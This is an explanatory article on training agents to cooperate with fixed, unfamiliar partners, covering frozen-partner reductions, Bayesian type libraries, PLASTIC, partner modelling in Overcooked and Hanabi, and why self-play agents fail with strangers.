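# Training agents to cooperate with fixed partners they cannot change

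## What does it mean to cooperate with a partner you cannot change?

A footballer who joins a pick-up match has to cooperate with people she has never met. She may not speak their language and has no say in how they play, so she has to do most of the adjusting. She will probably take the centre of the field if the others are weaker than she is, but may look for a supporting role if they are stronger. A software assistant faces the same problem when it meets a new user, as do warehouse robots that share a floor with robots from other manufacturers. One way to prepare an agent for this is to have it practise with partners whose behaviour stays the same while the agent learns. Research on robot football, a cooking video game and the card game Hanabi has used this approach, as has more recent work on chat assistants that practise on simulated users.

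The football example comes from *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), in which Stone, Kaminka and colleagues made the problem, known as ad hoc teamwork, a formal challenge for AI researchers. The challenge was to build a single agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every team member can contribute. Their other examples include rescue robots from different countries at an earthquake site and a new trading agent that must deal with old programs nobody can alter any more.

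The test compares two candidate agents by putting each in the same teams. The examiner draws a team from a pool of agents, checks that it reaches a minimum score on the task, then removes one member at random and tries each candidate in the empty place. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool. The result may not hold for another pool, because an agent that does well with one set of partners may do badly with another. Much of the later research is a debate over what the pool should contain.

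### The partner as part of the environment

The learner is the agent in training, the only one whose behaviour the designer controls. A partner, or teammate, is any other agent or person it must work with. At each step the game is in some state $s$, which in a kitchen game covers where the cooks stand, what they carry and what is in each pot. Every player picks an action, and a transition function $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After each step the players also receive a number called the reward. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

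In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game their interests partly agree and partly conflict, as with a buyer and a seller who both want a deal but at different prices.

A frozen partner is one whose policy stays the same while the learner trains. For example, two robots that meet head-on in a corridor can pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. Otherwise, they block each other. Suppose the partner keeps right with probability 0.8. If the learner keeps right, it gets past with probability 0.8 and gets stuck with probability 0.2. If it keeps left, these probabilities are swapped. They don't depend on the obstacle being another robot, so a door that jams one time in five would give the learner the same problem.

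Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out the general result. With two players, where $a_1$ is the learner's action, $a_2$ the partner's and $s'$ the next state, the transition function that the learner faces is

$$T_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2).$$

To compute it, go through everything the partner might do, weight each outcome by how likely the partner is to do it, and add up. The reward averages in the same way:

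$$R_1(s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\, R(s, a_1, a_2, s').$$

The learner then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, a Markov decision process, to which any standard method of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) applies. The solution, called the best response, is the policy that gives the learner the highest expected reward with that partner. This policy can differ from the partner's own. In the corridor, the best response is to keep right every time, which succeeds in 80 per cent of meetings. Imitating the partner by keeping right 80 per cent of the time would succeed in only 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

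In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) reduced a two-player game to a one-player game. They placed a model of a human player inside the game simulator, treated its choices as part of the game's dynamics, and trained an agent on the result.

The reduction fails once the partner learns too. The partner's policy then changes between episodes, and $T_1$ changes with it, so the learner's problem keeps changing, partly because of its own behaviour. Garrido-Merchán points out that the usual convergence guarantees no longer hold, which is a technical reason to freeze partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives a more practical reason, which is that the learner has to adapt to frozen partners because they cannot adapt to it. Agents that learn together, or with copies of themselves,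 tend to settle on habits that unfamiliar partners do not share.

Designers rarely stop at one frozen partner. They assemble a partner pool $\mathcal{P}$ and look for the best response to all of it, which Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, write as

$$\mathrm{BR}(\mathcal{P}) = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{P}}\,[J(\pi, \pi')],$$

where $J(\pi, \pi')$ is the expected total reward of the pair and the learner meets each member of the pool equally often. The pool is still part of the environment, but the environment now has a hidden component, namely which partner turned up. Say that half the robots in the corridor always keep right and half always keep left. Without memory, the learner gets past half the time whatever it does. With memory, it may lose the first meeting with a given robot and then passes that robot every time. Over ten meetings it averages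 9.5 successes, against 10 for a specialist that trained for that one robot. Sriraman and colleagues note that a best response to a pool generally pays some such price for adapting on the spot.

The same reasoning applies to a partner whose moves depend on an internal memory, such as an earlier decision about which pot to fill. If the learner can see that memory, it becomes part of the state. If not, the problem is still single-agent but partially observable, and the learner has to infer the memory from the history of play.

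### Three meanings of "fixed"

The word "fixed" causes confusion in this literature because it can refer to a training procedure, to the limits of the designer's authority, or to how the partner behaves during play. A partner can be fixed in one of these senses but not in another.

Freezing is a decision about training. The designer usually owns the training partners and could go on updating them, but chooses not to.

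A deployed agent may have partners that its maker cannot control. The maker of a warehouse robot cannot reprogram a competitor's machine or dictate how the warehouse staff work. Such partners may well learn. A cook who spends an afternoon beside a kitchen robot finds out what it is good at and changes how she works. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) allows for partners that have their own ways of learning and that the agent being trained cannot modify. An agent trained only with frozen partners can therefore meet partners that learn, which it never encountered in training.

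A partner can also follow a fixed rule and still react to the learner's actions. The standard example is tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Because the learner's last move determines the partner's next one, the learner faces a decision problem with just two states, one in which the partner is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect.

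Garrido-Merchán works out that when each round counts for 0.6 of the one before, the learner's best response is to alternate, defecting when the partner is about to cooperate and cooperating when it is about to defect. Alternating earns the learner about 7.81 in total and the partner 4.69, while steady cooperation would earn each of them 7.5. Steady cooperation becomes the best response when each round counts for more than two thirds of the one before. The definition of a best response does not protect the partner. This problem does not arise in a common-payoff game, because the learner cannot gain reward while the partner loses it.

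A partner's fixed rule can include learning. Stone and colleagues describe a case that two of them had analysed, in which two agents play a three-armed slot machine. The agent the designer controls knows what each arm pays on average and may pull any of them. Its partner may pull only the two worse arms, does not know their averages, and always picks whichever has paid best so far. The agent cannot change this rule, but it can influence what the partner learns, because the partner sees the results of the agent's pulls. Suppose the arms pay 10, 8 and 3 on average, and an unlucky early draw has led the partner to avoid the arm that pays 8. If the agent pulls that arm itself, it gives up 2 on average. If the result raises the partner's estimate enough, the team gains an average of 5 in every remaining round. Whether the pull is worth it therefore depends on how many rounds are left.

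Modern frozen partners are often reactive in this way. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) stress that the frozen networks in their tests choose moves based on the whole game so far, including the other player's actions. Sriraman and colleagues worry about pools in which no partner reacts enough. They argue that a learner trained only with inflexible partners becomes a pure follower, which goes along with a poor way of working even when its partner could have switched to a better one.

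### Who turns up at the test

Mirsky and colleagues reduce ad hoc teamwork to three assumptions:

- No prior coordination. The players do not assign roles, agree on signals or train together before the task begins. The learner may still know something about its partners, from an expert or from general experience. A newcomer to a drop-in match can guess that a fast player will make a good striker.
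- No control over teammates. The learner cannot rewrite its partners' policies or means of communication, or change the properties of the environment. It can influence what partners do, within whatever policies they already have.
- A shared objective. All players pursue the common task.

The last of these allows partners to have private goals and even quite different rewards, as long as these do not conflict with the common task. For example, a striker with a goal bonus in her contract still qualifies. However, *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) reports that the vast majority of existing work gives the learner and its partners the same reward function. Results from such games are weak evidence about partners with different goals.

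Ad hoc teamwork has two close relatives, zero-shot coordination and human-AI coordination. The three are easiest to tell apart by who the test partner is and what the designer knows about that partner. In ad hoc teamwork, the partner can be any competent agent, built by anyone with any method. The designer may know something about likely partners in advance, and the learner normally has time to watch its partner and adjust.

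*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines a narrower problem, zero-shot coordination, in which several designers train agents separately and want them to coordinate the first time they meet, like cars from different manufacturers in traffic. The designers may agree on a learning method beforehand, but not on any detail of the policies it produces. They have no recordings of the partner, and the agents have no time to update their policies once play begins. It helps that the designers know the partner was trained with the same method by someone with the same goal.

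In human-AI coordination, the partner is a person. No designer chose how that person learned to play, though recordings of other people playing may exist. Dizdarević and colleagues treat this as a special form of ad hoc teamwork in which the test partners play human strategies. Because trials with people are slow and expensive, researchers often substitute a human proxy, a model that imitates recorded human play. Dizdarević and colleagues built their proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi, then trained them further while keeping their play close to human style. A proxy is frozen, so a good score with one does not show how well the agent would do with people who change their play as they get to know it.

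Researchers use the terms "zero-shot coordination" and "ad hoc teamwork" inconsistently. Mirsky and colleagues classify zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork with identical rewards. Strouse and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms and write of zero-shot coordination with humans, although humans do not fit the assumption that partners share a training method. The test partner is therefore a better guide than the label to what an experiment tested.

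### Overcooked and Hanabi

A large share of the experiments use one of two games. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork research, still includes both in its standard tests, along with a simpler game about collecting food.

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked for research. Two cooks move around a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns a shared reward of 20, and the aim is to serve as many as possible before time runs out. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for example to pick up or put down an item. The kitchen has unlimited onions and dishes, but each cook can carry only one item at a time.

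Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, which later studies have kept.

| Layout | The kitchen | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One tight space for both cooks | Moving without getting in each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | A room for each cook: one has the serving area close by and the ingredients far from the pots, the other the reverse | Dividing the work so that each cook does what its room favours |
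| Coordination Ring | A single loop of floor | Settling on a direction; both clockwise works, both anticlockwise works, one of each ends in a blockage |
| Forced Coordination | Two closed rooms: one cook has the ingredients and dishes, the other the pots and the serving area | Planning jointly, with no risk of collision; neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a central counter | Finding the less obvious plan of passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them round |

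A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the partner follows it too. Coordination Ring is the clearest example. The best response to a frozen partner that walks clockwise is to walk clockwise, but an agent that has learned only this will collide with the first partner that goes the other way. Forced Coordination is difficult for a different reason. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) notes that the weaker cook limits the score there, since each cook has a job that the other cannot do.

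Scores from different studies are hard to compare directly. Carroll and colleagues report total reward over 400 steps, whereas Strouse and colleagues count soups delivered over 540 steps. A reward of 200 and a count of 10 both mean ten soups, but over different lengths of time. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions* also notes that versions of the game differ vastly in difficulty. Scores depend on the partner's skill too, since even a perfect agent serves few soups with a clumsy cook. *JaxAHT* corrects for this by dividing the pair's score by an estimate of what a best response would achieve with the same partner.

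Hanabi is a card game for two to five players in which each player sees everyone's cards except her own. The team tries to build five stacks, one per colour, from 1 up to 5, for at most 25 points. Giving a hint about the colour or rank of someone's cards uses one of eight shared tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. A third failed play ends the game with a score of zero. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that there are too few hints to identify every card a team needs, so skilled players also draw conclusions from why a teammate chose one hint over another. A stranger who draws different conclusions may well play the wrong card.

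## How can an agent work out what kind of partner it has?

An agent that may meet any partner from a pool benefits greatly from knowing which one it has met. With the robots in the corridor, one meeting is enough to tell. Most partners take longer to identify, because partners with quite different habits often make the same move. Researchers take two main approaches to this problem. Some give the agent a list of possible partners and have it keep a running probability for each. Others give it a neural network with a memory, train it with many partners, and check afterwards what the memory has stored.

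### Beliefs over a library of types

In the first approach, a type is a complete guess about how a partner behaves, implemented as a program that takes the history of play and returns a probability for each action the partner might take next. Experts can write types by hand, and software can generate them from the rules of the game or fit them to recordings. The range of possible behaviours is infinite, and the main reason to use a library of types is that the agent then has to tell only a small number of behaviours apart (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015, *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*). Each type also covers the whole game, so the agent can plan for situations it has not yet reached with this partner.

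The agent works through four steps:

1. Before play starts, give each type a prior probability. With nothing to go on, all types get the same one.
2. After each move by the partner, look up the probability that each type gave to that move, and multiply the type's current probability by it.
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Choose the next action, either by planning against the updated probabilities or by picking a stored policy that suits them.

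Steps 2 and 3 are Bayes' rule. Write $P(\theta)$ for the prior probability of type $\theta$, $\pi_\theta$ for its policy, $a_2^\tau$ for the partner's move at step $\tau$ and $H^\tau$ for the history before that move. The belief after $t$ moves is then

$$\Pr(\theta \mid H^t) = \frac{P(\theta)\,\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi_\theta(a_2^\tau \mid H^\tau)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi_{\theta'}(a_2^\tau \mid H^\tau)}.$$

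Suppose the library has two types. Type A goes left with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.3, and the agent initially considers them equally likely. The partner goes left, left, right.

| Partner's move | Probability under A | Probability under B | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Left | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.67 |

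The last figure is 0.128/0.191. The numerator is A's 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the denominator adds B's 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 to it. The one move to the right lowered the belief in A by more than the second move to the left had raised it.

The remaining doubt about the partner's type can change what the agent should do. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 if both go left, 2 if both go right, and nothing if they go different ways. If it assumed its partner was type A, it would go left, for an expected reward of 0.8 instead of 0.4. Under the full belief, the chance that the partner goes left again is 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.635. Going left is then worth 0.635 and going right is worth 2 × 0.365 = 0.73, so the agent should go right, even though A is twice as likely as B.

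All this assumes that the real partner is in the library. Suppose it goes left exactly half the time. Every pair of moves, one each way, multiplies the odds on A by (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.76. After 20 moves, ten each way, the belief in B has reached 0.94, and after 40 it is above 0.99. More observation makes the agent more certain that the partner goes left 30 per cent of the time, when the real figure is 50 per cent. The rule only compares types with each other, so a type can have a high probability and still predict the partner badly, if the rest of the library predicts it worse. Albrecht and colleagues therefore propose that the agent also run a separate statistical test during play to check whether a type's predictions match the partner's actual moves.

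Types whose behavior never varies cause a more abrupt failure. If type A always went left, a single move to the right by the partner would set A's probability to zero. Because the rule only multiplies, nothing the partner did later could raise that probability again.

### Planning against the belief

A belief is only useful if the agent can turn it into a choice of action. The standard way of doing so comes from Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*. They call it Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, after John Harsanyi, who brought types into game theory in 1967, and Richard Bellman, whose equation defines optimal control over time. For two players, the value of the learner's action $a_1$ in state $s$ is

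$$E(s, a_1) = \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta \mid H) \sum_{a_2} \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid H)\; Q(s, a_1, a_2),$$

$$Q(s, a_1, a_2) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\,\Big[R(s, a_1, a_2, s') + \gamma \max_{a_1'} E(s', a_1')\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The first line goes through the types, weights each by the current belief, and averages over what that type might do. The second adds the immediate reward to the value of the best continuation from wherever the game ends up. The agent takes the action with the highest $E$.

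The original method keeps the belief fixed while the planner looks ahead. Albrecht and colleagues later had the planner update the belief as it would change in each imagined future. An action's estimated value then includes the benefit of what it would reveal about the partner, so the agent needs no separate rule for experimenting. But computing time grows exponentially with quantities such as the number of players and actions, so practical versions for larger games sample a limited number of futures.

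The first serious test was a foraging game in which three players collected eight items of food on a 10 × 10 grid. Some items could be collected only if several players stood next to them and had enough combined skill. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy deliberately left the partners' true types out of the library. The partners followed either simple rules with limited sight, such as "go to the nearest food you can see", or learning algorithms, while the library held only the simple rules, with unlimited sight. Each partner also had a one-in-five chance of being "defective", meaning it switched type at random every 10 to 30 steps.

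Even so, the agent earned more than twice as much per time step as three learning algorithms that started without a library. A version that gave more weight to the partner's recent moves earned more than three times as much. The library-based agents finished about 83 per cent of games, against 73 to 75 per cent for the learning algorithms. Six people who each played all 1,000 games finished every one.

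The agent's beliefs in these games were often false. It regularly assigned a high probability to a simple rule when the partner was a learning algorithm. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy explain that the learning algorithms had come to behave much like those rules, so the mistake did little harm. An agent can often choose good actions using the wrong type, as long as that type predicts the partner's behaviour roughly correctly.

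They also tried the method on people, at a Royal Society science exhibition in 2012. The 427 participants, aged about 17 on average, chose either the prisoner's dilemma (186 people) or rock-paper-scissors (241) and played 20 rounds against the type-based agent and 20 against a learning algorithm. For the prisoner's dilemma, the library held five simple strategies, including tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, on the assumption that people switch between simple strategies rather than following a single complicated one.

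In the prisoner's dilemma, the two programs earned about the same, but the joint total was significantly higher with the type-based agent, so the gain went mainly to the human players. In over 28 per cent of the type-based agent's games, it and the human both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the learning algorithm. In rock-paper-scissors, where one player's win is the other's loss, the type-based agent won 53.7 per cent and the learning algorithm 44.0 per cent. The method maximises whatever reward the designer supplies, so knowing the partner's type helped the agent cooperate in the first game and beat people in the second.

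### Building the library from past teammates

Writing types by hand soon becomes laborious. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues instead had the agent build its library from earlier teammates. Their algorithm, PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation), has two forms, which differ in what the agent stores.

PLASTIC-Model stores a model of how each earlier teammate behaves. To build these models, the agent watches a team play and fits a decision tree that predicts a teammate's next move from features such as the other players' positions and that teammate's last two moves. With a new team, the agent keeps a probability for each tree. To choose a move, it simulates many possible futures, each using a tree drawn at random according to these probabilities, and picks the move that led to the best results.

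With PLASTIC-Policy, the agent practises with each earlier team and learns a separate policy for each. When it meets a new team, it uses the policy for whichever old team currently looks most probable. This requires no simulation, so it suits fast games that are hard to model. However, it ignores the probabilities of the other teams, which can lead to the wrong choice, as in the left-right example. It also needs a policy for each whole team, whereas PLASTIC-Model only needs a model of each kind of teammate.

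Both forms replace Bayes' rule with a more gradual update. The agent multiplies each type's weight by $1 - \eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the type gave to the partner's move and $\eta$ is at most 0.5. A type that gave the move zero probability therefore loses at most half its weight instead of all of it. In the left-left-right example with $\eta$ = 0.5, the belief in A ends at 0.58, compared with 0.67 under Bayes' rule. Barrett and colleagues expected this update to work better when no type exactly matches the partner, and they say that informal tests supported this.

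They also state that the forgiving rule converges on the true type whenever the library contains it, but this is false for some libraries of partly random types. For example, a partner might go left 60 per cent of the time, while the library contains one type that matches it exactly and another that always goes left. The average value of $1-p$ is 0.48 for the accurate type and 0.40 for the other, so with a small $\eta$ such as 0.1 the weight drifts slowly towards the wrong type. The rule favours types that often assign a high probability to the most common move, even if that probability is wrong.

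In the pursuit test, four predators chase a randomly moving prey on a 20 × 20 grid whose edges wrap around. They catch it by surrounding it on all four sides, and it then reappears elsewhere. The score is the number of catches in 500 steps. The unfamiliar teammates came from 41 programs that students had written for two university workshops, 29 from one year and 12 from another. Nobody had told the students about ad hoc teamwork. The agent replaced one predator in a team written by a single student.

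Barrett and colleagues compared PLASTIC-Model with a baseline agent that did exactly what the missing predator would have done. This is a strong baseline because it uses inside knowledge of the team, and students had designed each team to work with its own fourth member. PLASTIC-Model still averaged 13.36 catches, against 9.97 for the baseline, when it planned with a library of only four hand-written types, none of which matched the 29 student teams.

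Next, the agent learned its models by watching student teams for 50,000 steps each. It did best when Barrett and colleagues gave it the current team's actual program, slightly worse with a model learned from that team, and worse again when it had to pick that model out of 29. With only the other 28 models in the library, its score dropped further but stayed above the copy's. The ranking stayed the same when the library came from one year's class and the teammates from the other's, which makes it less likely that the agent was relying on quirks of a single course. The agent did better than with the old models alone when it could also watch its new teammates for 100 steps and combine this with its older data.

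All these student programs were written for the same assignment, and none learned during play. The result shows that independently written programs for one task can be similar enough for old models to work on new programs. It is weaker evidence about teammates that change their behavior.

In the soccer test, PLASTIC-Policy played on the attacking side in a simulated robot soccer league, starting from the opponents' half. The seven possible teams were six entrants from the 2013 RoboCup competition and a basic team that many entrants had built on. Barrett and colleagues count them as seven previously unknown teams, but the agent had practised with each for 100,000 episodes. It did not know which of the seven it had joined. The test therefore measures how well the agent recognises familiar teams, and the pursuit test is better evidence about unfamiliar ones.

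To recognise a team, the agent found the most similar situation in its records of each team, compared what happened next in those records with what it had just seen, and shifted its belief towards the teams that matched. After five episodes, it ranked the right team first 90 per cent of the time.

In the two-against-two version, a single policy trained on data from all seven teams scored in 38.2 per cent of episodes. An agent that tried out the seven policies and counted goals reached 41.8 per cent, but only after about 10,000 episodes. Within the 25 episodes of the test, PLASTIC-Policy matched an agent that knew the team from the start. In the four-against-five version, it was significantly better than both the single policy and the goal-counting agent from the third episode on. Every movement a teammate makes gives some information about who it is, while goals are rare and depend heavily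 on luck. Knowing the team added only a few goals per hundred attempts, so an agent that needed thousands of episodes to identify it would hardly have benefited.

### When beliefs settle and when they mislead

The main positive result is that an agent using Bayes' rule will eventually predict its partner's moves as accurately as possible, provided that the partner keeps one type throughout, the library contains that type, and no type starts with probability zero. Albrecht and colleagues took this result from work on repeated games by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer and extended it to games with changing states.

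An agent can predict every move its partner makes without having identified the partner's type, and so be wrong about how the partner would respond to something new. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of two types that cooperate as long as the learner does. Once the learner defects, one type starts defecting for good with probability 0.1, the other with probability 0.5. If the learner always cooperates, the two types make identical moves, so its belief about which type it faces never shifts from the prior. It predicts every move correctly but learns nothing about how risky it would be to defect.

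Partners that switch between types are harder to identify. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the partner changes between them at random. Once it has played both actions, Bayes' rule has assigned zero probability to both types and the belief is undefined. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original solution was to add up the probabilities that a type gave to the partner's moves instead of multiplying them, so that a single zero does not permanently rule out the type. They also used this sum to give recent moves more weight in the foraging game and with the exhibition visitors.

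Adding can also fail to identify the partner's type. If the partner always plays A, and the library contains the correct type and one that plays A or B with equal probability, each move adds 1 to the first type's total and 0.5 to the second's. The belief settles at two thirds and one third however long the game lasts, whereas Bayes' rule would converge on the correct type. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) proves that adding gives the true mix of types if, in the long run, the types almost never favour the same action and each one acts almost without randomness. Human habits are unlikely to meet either condition.

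An agent with several partners can also mispredict them if it keeps a separate belief about each one, because it then ignores any correlation between their actions. Suppose two partners each play A half the time and B half the time but never choose the same action. The agent will give each of the four combinations a probability of a quarter, although two of them never occur. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy show that a joint belief over combinations solves this, but its size grows exponentially with the number of players.

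Albrecht and Ramamoorthy show that the share of correct predictions a library makes is a poor guide to whether the agent will fail. In their example, the partner alternates left, right, left, right, and the task is finished as soon as the agent picks the same side. One library contains a type that always goes right and another that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict that the partner will go right on its second move, so the agent finishes by then at the latest. A second library contains a single type, which alternates but starts on the right. With this library, the agent picks the wrong side every time, always expecting to succeed, and the task never ends. They call such a library critical. They suggest adding a type that learns from the partner's observed moves. As its predictions improve, the agent's belief shifts towards it and the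 agent stops repeating its mistake.

The choice of prior probabilities also matters, even though observation eventually outweighs any prior above zero. Albrecht and colleagues found in a large set of experiments that the prior can significantly affect long-term payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans. A bad early guess can lead the agent into a course of play from which it does not recover.

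### Partner models that nobody designed

A learner may not need a library. If it has a memory and trains with varied partners, it can earn more reward by keeping track of its partner, so training alone might produce something like a belief. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this in the game Overcooked in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. Their agent was a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers from one time step to the next as its memory. It trained only on reward from the game, with no instruction to predict or describe its partner.

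The partners were frozen and could do two jobs, putting ingredients in the pot and serving soup. They differed in how many time steps they had to wait between actions on each job, so one partner might be quick at adding ingredients and slow at serving. In training, the waits ranged from 1 to 9 steps, and the test partners were new combinations with waits from 0 to 10. Unusually, the agent also had an extra action that set which of the two jobs its partner worked on.

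Across five kitchens, this agent outscored one without a memory and one that had trained with a single partner. It also tended to put partners on the job they were faster at. Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the agent's memory held information about the partner. A linear probe is a very simple model, trained here to predict the partner's speed at one of the jobs from the numbers in the memory. They tested the probes on episodes not used for training. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers, but they became steadily more accurate as play went on.

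They then removed the agent's power to assign jobs but kept the varied partners. The probes now recovered much less about partner speed, less even than from the memory of the agent that had trained with only one partner. Training with varied partners was therefore not enough for the agent to form a model of its partner; it also needed to make a decision that depended on the partner's abilities. Consistent with this, when the agent was much faster than its partners during training, it learned to play without taking them into account.

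A successful probe shows that an agent's memory contains information about its partner, but other evidence is needed to show that the agent uses it. The single-partner agent had never needed to tell partners apart, yet its memory still held some information about their speed, perhaps because a slow cook leaves visible traces in the kitchen that any memory would retain. Mon-Williams and colleagues provide some evidence of use. They trained an agent on episodes in which the partner was sometimes swapped halfway through for one with the opposite strengths, then tested how it responded to such a swap. Soup production recovered, and the agent moved the new partner to the job that suited it. The contents of its memory also became more like those from episodes played entirely with the second kind of partner.

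In a further experiment, the agent could not see its partner. It received only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding, while its partners ranged from competent to almost completely random. It produced 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without a memory. The agent could still learn about its partner from whether the soup was ready when it should have been.

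One limitation of this work is that the agent could assign jobs to a partner that obeyed at once and never objected, unlike most human colleagues. Mon-Williams and colleagues also studied only one game, and the only abilities the memory had to track were two speeds. The experiments show that a partner model can arise without anyone designing it, at least when the relevant facts are this simple.

### Partners who are out of sight

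Most Overcooked experiments let the agent see the whole kitchen. A robot in a real building loses sight of its partners whenever they go round a corner, and then has to guess where they are as well as what they are like. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* by combining the two approaches. Their agent has a recurrent memory, but they also train part of it explicitly to predict the partner.

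The main test is a cooking game called Burrito, in which each agent sees only a 7 × 7 window centred on itself. Alongside the memory it uses for choosing actions, the agent has a second one for tracking the partner. During training, this second memory has to answer several questions:

- Where is the partner now, and where will it be some steps later? The correct answer is deliberately blurred. It mixes the partner's true position with all the places it could have reached since the agent last saw it, and after a long absence the second part spreads over the whole map.
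- What will the partner do in the next few steps?
- What does it tend to do over the longer run?

During training, the agent's estimates of its partner's position and moves are scored against records of the real ones. Once in use, the agent must make these estimates from its own view alone. It chooses its actions using the estimates and a measure of how uncertain it is about the partner's location.

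Yang and colleagues also changed how they produce training partners. As in two earlier methods, GAMMA and GOAT, they trained a generative model that imitates a range of partners and can produce new ones. Different partners can look alike when the model learns from only one agent's narrow view. So Yang and colleagues first trained a version on both agents' combined views, then used it to train a version that receives only one agent's view.

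With 12 partners that the agent had not trained with, the method scored 249.0 in an open kitchen, against 165.5 for the best competitor. It scored 125.8 against 77.3 on a ring-shaped layout, and 78.1 against 61.5 in a hallway. In a layout that forces each cook into a separate role, the difference was negligible, at 25.4 against 24.0, with a standard error of 8.9 on the first figure. The relative gain was largest on the ring. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a partner on a narrow loop has few places to go, so its position is easier to guess.

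They also took the method apart in the open kitchen:

| Improved partner generator | Predicts partner's behaviour | Predicts partner's location | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 163.3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 183.1 |
| Yes | No | No | 181.6 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 211.0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 213.2 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 249.0 |

The agent in the first row already had a recurrent memory, so comparing it with the other rows helps show whether memory alone is enough. With the improved generator, adding both predictions raised the reward from 181.6 to 249.0, far more than chance would explain. With the older generator, they raised it by only about 20 points, and that gain is uncertain because the two scores have standard errors of 10.6 and 12.3. Learning to predict partners seems to help mainly when the training partners differ in ways worth predicting, so the choice of pool matters here too.

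Yang and colleagues tested when the agent relied on its predictions by blocking them from reaching the part of the agent that chooses actions. This changed the agent's choices only slightly while the partner was in view. The effect grew once the partner had disappeared, then shrank after a long absence, when the agent had little left to base a guess on. Blocking the predictions reduced reward the most with the partners that spent the most time out of sight.

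Sixty-six people each played Burrito with the new agent, with GAMMA and with GOAT, without being told which was which. They earned the most with the new agent and most often ranked it first for ease of cooperation. Because the new agent differed from the other two in both its training partners and its predictions, the trial cannot show how much people benefited from the predictions alone.

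## Why do agents trained with copies of themselves fail with strangers?

The agents in the last section learned to tell partners apart by training with many of them, but an agent trained in self-play trains only with copies of itself, which change as it changes. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. But in cooperative games, it often produces agents that score almost perfectly with their own copies and very badly with anyone else, even agents from a second run of the same training program.

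### When a partner's mistake helps and when it hurts

Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small games. In each, the agent chooses left or right, and then a person also chooses left or right. The agent plans as if the person will choose perfectly.

The first game is zero-sum, so whatever the agent wins, the person loses. The agent goes right because it gets 3 there even if the person makes their best reply. The person makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the second game, both players receive the same reward. The agent goes left because the best outcome there gives each of them 8. The person makes a mistake again, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

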